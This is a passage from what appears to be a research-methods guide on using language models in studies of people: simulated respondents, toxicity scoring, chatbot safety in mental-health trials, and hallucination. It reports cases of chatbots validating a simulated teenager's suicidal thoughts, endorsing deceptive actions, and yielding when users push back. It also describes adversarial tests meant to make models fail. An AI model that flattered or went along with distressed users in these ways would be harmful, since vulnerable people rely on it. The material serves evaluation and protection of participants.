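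When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to the training text, which rarely identifies its author. The words "a blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of which sighted people may have written. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote. This helped less for White identities, and it doesn't work for blindness because names don't indicate it.

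Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Simulacrum of Stories*, found a similar problem in interviews. Nineteen qualitative researchers each repeated one of their own interview studies with GPT-4-turbo in place of the participants, and compared the result with a transcript from the original. The researchers wrote 44 descriptions and conducted 179 turns of conversation. At first, many were surprised by how closely the model's answers matched what their participants had told them.

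Problems emerged as the researchers continued interviewing the model. One researcher had it simulate a low-income Latina student newly admitted to an elite university, then a student with no stated background. The model described the second student as having started preparing early, with plenty of resources and family support. Its answers as the first student dwelt on what her community lacked and overlooked the community's strengths. The study included 19 US-based researchers, most of them academics, and a single model, so it can show what experienced interviewers notice but not how often such failures occur.

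### Differences within a group disappear

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When they sorted answers into five categories, such as five degrees of political ideology, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When asked about being non-binary, models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one real participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

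Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that fitted its training text perfectly would reproduce the full range of opinions in it. Later training on human ratings probably narrows the range further. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a finding, stated in another paper's title, that instruction-tuned models "cannot sample from distributions they can describe". Such a model may correctly describe a group as split 60 to 40 on an issue but give the majority answer nearly every time it plays a member of that group.

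Raising GPT-4's temperature did not make its answers as varied in meaning as people's, even at a setting of 1.4, where the model wrote nonsense.

Flattening human variation is especially harmful when a study is about unusual people. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that models reproduced differences between experimental conditions reasonably well, but missed the variability in how much people buy, including the extremes. In an alcohol survey, those extremes would include the heavy drinkers researchers most need to understand.

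Kapania and colleagues' interviews with GPT-4-turbo lacked a different kind of variety, the contradictions within one person's account. An occupational therapist in one of the original studies first gave the recommended answer, that staff try not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but by the fourth day admitted that they often do. GPT-4-turbo gave only the recommended answer.

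### Right averages, wrong relationships

Suppose 40% of city residents and 60% of rural residents support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. A simulation that swaps these figures still gives the correct overall support of 50%.

Political scientists found errors of this kind when they used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to simulate 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. They gave the model each person's demographics and politics and asked it 30 times to rate groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a loose standard, and the order of the groups was largely right.

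The team then used regression to relate the ratings to respondents' characteristics. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of these had the opposite sign. So about 15% of all the coefficients would have misled a researcher about the direction of a relationship. Simulated partisans were also more extreme than real ones, often by 10 to 20 points, which made American society look more hostile than it is. Leaving politics out of the descriptions made the errors for politically charged groups much larger. When the team repeated a prompt three months later, after OpenAI had updated the model, the distribution of answers had changed.

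That model dates from 2023, but the problem persists in newer work. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four characteristics tested, but not for race. It predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents (a coefficient of −0.41), whereas the real difference was small and in the other direction (0.11). It also missed almost all of a real difference between city and county residents. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that models simulating who is susceptible to misinformation give too much weight to people's attitudes and neglect their social networks.

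### More detail and newer models

A fuller description of each person might solve these problems. A digital twin is a simulated participant built from one real person's earlier answers or interviews. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and the twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation between those answers shows how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

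| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None: random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None: model only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as specific people, were 75% accurate, while random answers reach 63%. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were almost no more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people.

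An earlier study built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. It reported that the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the study's data are not public, so outsiders can't judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The twins thus stereotyped groups and also understated the variety of opinion within them. A paper in Nature Human Behaviour,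 cited in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), concludes that simulated responses about economic preferences in 74 countries are weak proxies for human ones.

Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulated responses came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A likely reason is that the models' training data contains many published polls about Trump and few about a new issue. Using newer models or combining models did not help. The survey company Verasight published this work and also *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which reports that synthetic data missed the margins in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared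 with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results, but they agree with those of Peng and colleagues, who are academics.

### Where simulation can help

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge five serious faults in current simulations: too little diversity, systematic bias, sycophancy (answers that please the user), poor generalisation to new settings, and "alienness", meaning results that look accurate but arise in a way unlike human behaviour. They consider all five tractable. For now, they recommend cautious use in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false lead.

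Some evidence supports using simulated respondents to pilot surveys. In the preregistered test where they got the window question wrong, they ranked 22 candidate survey questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). They were worse at ranking the questions by how much they would divide people (0.31, below the threshold set in advance), which researchers often need to learn from a pilot. Training the model further on an earlier wave of the survey improved this second ranking, although the simulated answers still varied too little.

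Teams should not use simulated answers to decide how many people to recruit. In the ANES simulation, the ChatGPT data implied that 33 partisans would be enough to detect a change in polarisation since 2012 with 99% power. With the real effect size and variance, about 300 would be needed.

Simulated people can also help a team think of possibilities, such as ways users might misuse an app. Wang and colleagues found that the personas didn't need a race, gender or disability for this. Random personas, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models, so there is little reason to risk stereotypes by using demographic ones.

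Most of the researchers Kapania and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable using simulated answers as data. Some saw a use in training students or testing an interview guide when participants are hard to find, but they did not agree on any single application. One warned that a pilot with a model could steer the whole project towards topics real participants would not have raised.

### What better models can and cannot fix

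Outsider portrayals, missing variance and wrong coefficients are measurable errors that developers may reduce. Wang and colleagues expect the first two to persist as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, but they don't extend this claim to models trained differently, for example on text linked to its author's identity. A less sycophantic model might also challenge a researcher's assumptions, as human participants do. One interviewer assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information about their work, until some drivers told her they had all the information they needed.

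Improving the models does not solve the problem of consent. The people whose posts were used to train a model never agreed to speak for their group, and a simulated participant has no personal reason to refuse a question or withdraw. A researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive practice but did not want to discuss it. A model standing in for that worker could invent a plausible story, and the study would then contain the kind of disclosure the worker had chosen not to make.

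Models also have no lived experience to report. When a blind woman describes being turned away from a polling station, her account is evidence that it happened. A model's account may be just as detailed and entirely typical, but it doesn't describe an actual event. Wang and colleagues add that disability research has an ugly history of substitution, in which sighted people in blindfolds have stood in for blind people. Even if a model imitated a group perfectly, using it in place of the group would leave its members with no say in how the study describes them.

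The Pew Research Center makes a similar argument about polling. It accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of a poll is to ask real people. Its policy is not to create or model synthetic public opinion (Deane 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

A team also can't know whether a simulation works for a new question without collecting the human answers it was meant to replace. Success on old questions is weak evidence that it will work on new ones, given the gap in accuracy between Trump's approval rating and less familiar topics.

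### Checking simulated answers against real ones

The team should compare means, variances and regression coefficients within each group it intends to describe. Suppose it asks 200 rural men over 60 to rate their trust in doctors from 0 to 10, and simulates 200 more. The table assumes that the answers roughly follow a bell curve.

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Variance | 6.0 | 2.0 |
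| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 95% margin of error for the mean | ±0.34 | ±0.20 |
| Share with a rating below 3 | 11% | 2% |
| People needed per group to detect a half-point difference with 80% power | 377 | 126 |

Most of the men who distrust doctors are missing from the simulated data, and they may be the ones who avoid hospital. A comparison of means would not reveal this. A team that relied on the simulated variance would recruit 126 people per group and have only about a 37% chance of detecting the difference, instead of 80%. The simulated margin of error also doesn't measure uncertainty about real people. With 20,000 simulated answers, it would shrink to ±0.02, but the team would know no more about rural men.

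Adding random noise could triple the variance, but because the noise would be unrelated to income, health or anything else about the men, a correlation of 0.30 between trust and income would fall to 0.17. Improving one measure can easily worsen another, as described in the title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026). The team therefore has to report all the checks together.

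For the coefficients, the team can combine the real and simulated data in one regression:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cs* + *d*(*s* × *x*)

Here *y* is the answer, *x* is a characteristic such as income, and *s* is 1 for simulated answers and 0 for real ones. The real relationship between income and trust is *b*, and the simulated one is *b* + *d*. If *b* is 0.4 and *d* is −0.6, the simulated relationship is −0.2, the reverse of the real one. When the human sample is small, a *d* that is not statistically significant is only weak evidence that the two relationships match, so the team should also report the margin of error for *d*.

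With about 100 people per group, a team can estimate the variance to within roughly a third, which is precise enough to detect a shortfall like the one in the table. Estimating coefficients usually takes more people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that earlier studies gave no principled way to decide where scarce human responses are most valuable. A team must check the result against different answers from those it used to adjust its prompts, or the result will look better than it should.

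Teams also choose how to validate a simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists methods used in published studies. One study matched means and standard deviations by country, while another measured how accurately the simulation predicted held-back human answers. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the simulation look good.

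### What a protocol should state

If simulated answers only help to draft a questionnaire, a sentence or two in the protocol may be enough. If they will support findings, the protocol should cover the following:

- What the simulated answers are for, which conclusions will depend on them, and why the team cannot ask real people instead.
- Which groups the team will simulate, what the descriptions contain and where the details come from. If they come from real people, as with digital twins, the protocol should state whether those people consented to this use.
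- The same details of the model, prompt and settings as in a labelling study, plus the number of runs per description.
- The number of real people in each group whose answers will serve as the comparison, and the limits that the simulation must meet. For example, the team might discard the simulated data for any group whose variance is less than 80% of the human variance, or in which a main coefficient has the wrong sign.
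- How the team will combine the two kinds of data. The correction used for model-made labels also works here, with simulated answers in place of labels, but it requires a random sample of real people.
- How publications will mark simulated answers, which should never count towards the number of participants.

A study of what it is like to belong to a group should not use a model in place of the group's members, even if the model does well on validation checks. When recruitment is difficult, interviews with eight members of the group are still better evidence than 8,000 simulated interviews. If the topic could distress participants, researchers can work with members of the community to decide what to ask and how.

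## Toxic and dangerous output

A language model's output can harm real participants, though not simulated ones. For someone who is already unwell, a friendly reply can do more harm than a rude one.

### Rude comments and dangerous advice

The field's standard definition of toxicity comes from the Perspective API, a free service that scores texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably discourage others from taking part in the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that toxic comments don't reliably drive people away. In one experiment they cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The people who labelled Jigsaw's training data also followed a looser rule that let them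 mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive others away.

The MIT category from the first section is broader than Jigsaw's definition because it also includes unsafe advice and encouragement of harmful acts. Suppose a participant with an eating disorder tells a chatbot that she skipped lunch, and it praises her willpower. The reply is polite, so it falls outside Jigsaw's definition, but it fits the MIT category because it encourages her to harm herself.

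The narrow definition is enough for a study that counts insults in online comments. If participants interact with a model, the study needs the wide definition, and its protocol should list the dangerous replies that are likely given the topic, such as diet tips in a study of eating disorders.

### How it happens without malicious intent

Some toxic output comes directly from the training text. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had five early models generate text without a prompt. Within 100 attempts, each model typically produced at least one text that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. One model was much less toxic when set to write in the style of Wikipedia.

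Training text can also lead a model to give responses that are inappropriate but not abusive. The Dartmouth College team behind the therapy chatbot Therabot first tried training it on internet forums and psychotherapy transcripts. According to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*, the chatbot then produced clichés such as "Your problems stem from your relationship with your mother."

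Models also tend to continue in the tone of the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts led to toxic output from the small open model Mistral 7B in 99.5% of cases, though models with explicit safety training did better. An assigned persona can have a similar effect. If a team studying online harassment has a model play a hostile commenter, the model may imitate the way such people write, including their slurs. The team wants some hostility but can't fix in advance how much each participant will get.

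A helpful answer can be dangerous when the user is distressed. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an earlier test of this. In one case, a user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges. On average, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the cases, compared with 7% for human therapists. Models also tend to agree with people. Another study the paper cites found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving others.

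Dangerous output gets worse in long conversations. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), four chatbots talked to a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 checked on her safety after her first message. Later in its conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro called her wish to escape through suicide a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok 4.3, also later in its conversation, gave her crisis lines but validated her suicidal thoughts.

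### Who is exposed

Participants are at the greatest risk, but each reads only their own conversation, while the staff who monitor a study may read every one. MedPath reports that one of Therabot's lead researchers personally monitored every message in its trial. This work includes reading participants' accounts of suicidal thoughts as well as the model's output. The protocol should therefore limit how much one person reads and specify who will support that person.

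Readers encounter toxic or dangerous material when a paper quotes it or a team releases its data. Peart and colleagues put a content warning at the top of their paper. Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores and record ID numbers for 5.9 million pieces of text, but not the texts themselves.

### From prompts to toxicity scores

*RealToxicityPrompts* established the usual way to measure toxicity. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. A model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scored them. Two formulas summarise the scores for *N* prompts:

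expected maximum toxicity = (sum of the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt) ÷ *N*

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more) ÷ *N*

Expected maximum toxicity measures how bad the worst output for a prompt is on average, and toxicity probability measures how often a prompt leads to any toxic output. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

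With harmless prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50. With toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.87. These results are dated, since GPT-3 lacked the safety training of current chatbots, but people still misread the metric. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 outputs for a prompt is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a score of 0.50 would mean that about 2.7% of outputs were toxic, not half. Under the same assumption, the model would score 0.24 with 10 attempts, the number that *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) also describes the toxic fraction, the share of all outputs that the classifier flags, which does not rise with the number of attempts.

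People can do the scoring instead of a classifier. Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, asked models 30 questions, five times each, and had two dentists judge every answer. They counted a question as harmful if either dentist marked any of its five answers as harmful. This rule is strict, but a single bad answer about a drug dose can injure someone. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, 56% of questions counted as harmful. A prompt written to make the answers safer reduced this to 30%, though they tried it only in Polish.

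### Rare per message, common over a study

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous or inappropriate reply once in every 2,000 messages. A tester who reads 100 replies has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A participant who receives 260 replies over a month has a 12% chance of getting at least one bad reply:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.12

If the study has 100 such participants, they receive 26,000 replies in total, and the team should expect about 13 bad ones. The chance that none will be bad is about two in a million. Heavy users are much more likely to receive at least one bad reply, with a 54% chance for someone who receives 1,557 replies.

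The formula assumes that every reply is equally likely to be bad, but bad replies probably cluster in conversations with people who are unwell. Fewer participants would then receive one, but some would receive several, and the expected total would still be 13 bad replies. A team would need about 6,000 test replies without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 2,000, by the audit-sample rule in the first section.

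### Dialects and reclaimed words

Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes with some groups' language than with others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. When the researchers told human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. Davidson and colleagues found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

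The bias remains in tools researchers can download today. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested the open classifier toxic-bert and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. Its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high for African American English.

Words for identities also cause errors. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also over-flagged reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves) and comments that argue against hate, but missed much of the indirectly worded hatred aimed at minorities. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

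In a study that only measures toxicity, these errors distort comparisons between groups, as with any labelling model. A live filter can also harm participants. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever a message scores above a threshold may cut off gay men describing their own lives, and the study then loses participants it needs.

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to detoxify models. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on text that Perspective rated as non-toxic, which lowered its toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. Banning a list of offensive words lowered it only to 0.43. But if the classifier wrongly flags a dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this makes models worse at understanding and writing the affected communities' language. Developers who evaluate the finished model with the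 same classifier won't notice the loss.

Leaving all the abuse in is not a good solution, since much of it targets the same communities. For a study, this means that a low toxicity score is weak evidence of how well a chatbot understands the participants. Researchers have to test that separately, with people who speak the way the participants do.

### The end of the Perspective API

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They argue that researchers should build and govern such tools themselves, because a company can change or withdraw its tools at any time.

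Their best evidence is that Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions or a record of changes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a well-known benchmark. A team that compared its new scores with older published ones could have mistaken the update for progress in making models safer.

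Some researchers also used the tool to measure political incivility, which it was not designed to do. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human coders never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. It also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation.

Still, the dependence on Perspective was understandable, because it was free, covered 18 languages and detected real-world hate speech better than academic models, although its performance was poor in absolute terms. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that its faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their tools.

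They advise teams to archive their scores with the dates and thresholds, and to use human labels or open models with fixed versions for new work. A team in the middle of a study should also score one set of texts with both Perspective and its replacement before Perspective shuts down. Otherwise, it will not be able to tell whether a change in scores comes from the data or the new tool.

### The classifiers that replace it

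The options differ in who defines toxicity. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it uses Jigsaw's definition. It covers seven languages. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint has 13 fixed categories, and silent updates remain a problem because OpenAI can change the model behind it. With guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, users can supply their own definition in a prompt. They can also do this with a general-purpose language model.

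*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared such models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three moderation tools on medical queries.

| Classifier | Test material | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | Medical queries | Under 2% | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Medical queries | Under 2% | 6.4% |
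| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Medical queries | 54% | Near zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Seven benchmarks | 19% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Seven benchmarks | 8% | 27% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Seven benchmarks | 54% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seven benchmarks | 8% | 85% |

The results that make ShieldGemma look like the obvious choice apply to medical queries. Hu found that guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the areas their documentation covers. A team therefore needs to test its filter on messages like those its participants will write.

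In a study with 26,000 messages, even a false positive rate of 1.3% means about 340 false alarms, probably far more than the real ones. Staff who see repeated false alarms may start dismissing all alarms without reading the messages.

### Therabot and other trials

The 2025 trial of Therabot was the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies. The researchers randomly assigned 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The participants knew which group they were in, and a waiting list is a weak comparison.

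Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that more than 90% of Therabot's replies in earlier tests were consistent with good therapeutic practice. At that rate, a whole trial could still produce a great many poor replies. The team added safeguards. A separate model screened messages for signs of crisis, and when it found any, the app showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff read all the chatbot's replies, but only after participants had received them, and contacted participants to correct the inappropriate ones.

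*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the Dartmouth research centre C4TBH, reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They intervened another 13 times to correct the chatbot, Therabot, for instance after it gave medical advice. Together, that is roughly one intervention for every four people with access. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, with a maximum of 1,557. They sent about 26,000 in total, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, as in the example above.

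The Therabot trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). A trial with sicker participants would probably need more interventions. Of the 21 chatbot studies Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, most reported no human monitoring during use, and none defined what counts as an adverse event. Without a definition, papers can disagree about the same trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues count Therabot's 13 corrections as adverse events, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes the trial as having none.

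Woebot Health took a more restrictive approach in a two-week trial, described by Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. Messages with signs of danger never reached the language model, and a program checked every reply before the participant saw it. Before the trial, testers playing 42 invented users found no failures. Afterward, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and again found none, although a hungover participant was told that drinking too much "can mean having a good time". That reply broke none of the team's written rules. Finding no failures in 2,207 replies is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 740.

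### Tests with simulated people in distress

Newer tests put current models through simulated crises, and teams can run them before anyone enrols. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write an everyday conversation of 21 messages in which the user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version puts all five signs in the last message, and the other spreads them over the conversation. Two of the workers decided how strong the final reply should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The table shows how often each model met that standard.

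| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of conversations. Peart and colleagues also scored only the last reply, so a model got no credit for raising the matter earlier. They ran the models without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) or the extra safeguards of commercial apps. A research team that builds a chatbot directly on one of these models also starts without them, so the results are more relevant to studies than to the public apps.

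Instructions can reduce unsafe responses but don't eliminate them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations with adolescents and found that a prompt about teenagers' needs reduced failures on its safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. The rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk remained at 52%. When the simulated teenagers pushed back, the chatbots became more likely to give way on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse.

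Most of these failures are omissions, which a toxicity classifier can't detect. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians had written or revised. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for calming the situation. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they missed at least one required step towards help, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations.

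Rein and colleagues also released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make one model fail. The model failed in 18 of them, most often by going along with the user. A test of three or four messages would have missed many of these failures, although the results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### "They see this every day anyway"

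Researchers may argue that participants meet such content in daily life, so the study adds no more than minimal risk. This is reasonable for some studies. Adults who read comment sections will not be shocked by a rude comment in a study, and in a UK survey that Peart and colleagues cite, 33% of people had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. A monitored study may even be safer than the chatbots participants would otherwise use.

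Researchers are responsible for what a chatbot tells participants in their study. They choose the model, write its instructions, recruit people because they are depressed and remind them every day to use the chatbot. Participants may also trust a chatbot more when a university has approved it. Nearly three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, so a bad reply could easily have gone unchallenged without monitoring.

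Daily life is also a poor standard when it is itself dangerous. In another UK survey, 11% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said they had received harmful information about suicide. No committee should accept that rate in a study just because it is normal elsewhere. The daily-life argument is strongest for mild, familiar and impersonal content, and weakest when a model gives personal advice to people recruited because they are vulnerable.

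Researchers don't always accept this responsibility. In *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the human-computer interaction researchers they studied foresaw harmful outputs but rarely dealt with them fully in their own projects. One reason these researchers gave was that they couldn't control models other people had built. But they could still filter a model's output, choose a different model or decide not to let participants talk to one.

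### Tests before enrolment and a plan for escalation

A reviewer should ask for test results from the complete system, including its prompt, filters and memory. *EMPATH* (2026) evaluates deployed chatbots in this way, with simulated users who speak US English or Mexican Spanish. *VERA-MH* (2026) is a narrower test of safety with suicidal users. Neither can replace test conversations on the study's own topic, which should meet these conditions:

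- They are as long as real conversations will be, with signs of distress both in one message and spread out. Some simulated users refuse help or argue.
- The team runs each one several times, in every language of the study, and reports the total number of replies as well as the failures.
- Clinicians judge at least a random sample, and they look for missing help as well as harmful content.
- The team reports how often the filter misses danger and how often it flags harmless messages, including messages in participants' dialects and with reclaimed words.
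- The team repeats the tests whenever the model, prompt or filter changes.

The escalation plan should cover dangerous situations and dangerous replies separately, because a model can respond badly to someone who has said nothing alarming. It should also state which events count as adverse and which of those pause the study (see "A worked review of one study").

| Event | Immediate response | What staff do |
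|---|---|---|
| A participant mentions suicide, self-harm or abuse | The app shows crisis contacts for the participant's location | A named clinician reads the conversation within a stated time and phones if it meets a written threshold |
| The model gives a dangerous reply | The filter blocks it, if it detects it | Staff correct any reply that got through, record it and search other conversations for the same fault |
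| The filter flags a harmless message | The conversation continues | Staff record the error and check whether some groups trigger it more often |

The plan also needs a next step for participants who decline the first offer of help. *EMPATH* gives the example of a chatbot that repeats the same emergency number after the user has refused to call it. The team can write these messages in advance, so a committee can ask to read the exact wording.

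Staffing depends on the number of alerts. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that 8% of participants in a pilot with low-risk users triggered at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. A study of people with suicidal thoughts should plan for far more alerts.

Dartmouth reports that use of Therabot sometimes rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A team that checks alerts at nine in the morning may respond too late. A team without night staff could close the chat overnight and show crisis contacts instead, but participants would then lose the chatbot when some of them most want to use it.

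## Why models make things up, and how invention can be detected

A clinician can often recognise a dangerous reply just by reading it, but an invented fact usually reads like a true one. To detect it, a reader has to compare it with something else, and the right comparison depends on the kind of hallucination.

### Contradictions, additions and falsehoods

Suppose an interview participant says that she stopped taking her tablets in March, and a model summarises the transcript. If the summary says she stopped in May, it contradicts its source. If it gives the right month but says she stopped because of side effects, when she gave no reason, it adds to its source. The addition may be true, but it still counts as a hallucination because nothing in the transcript supports it.

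Output can also be false about the world, most obviously when a model answers without any source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year.

An intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the source or prompt. Researchers use "extrinsic hallucination" less consistently. Some mean unsupported additions, while others, including Kalai and colleagues, mean output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses "input hallucination" for inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. That term covers both the wrong month and the invented side effects.

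A checker can find contradictions and additions from the transcript alone, but needs outside evidence to find falsehoods. For example, a summary of a fraudulent paper can match the paper perfectly and still be false.

### Why rare facts go wrong

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations would arise even if the training text contained no errors. They start from the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements come from the training text, and half are random but plausible errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold.

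Generating a valid statement is in a sense harder than recognising one, because the model has to avoid every plausible error at once. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

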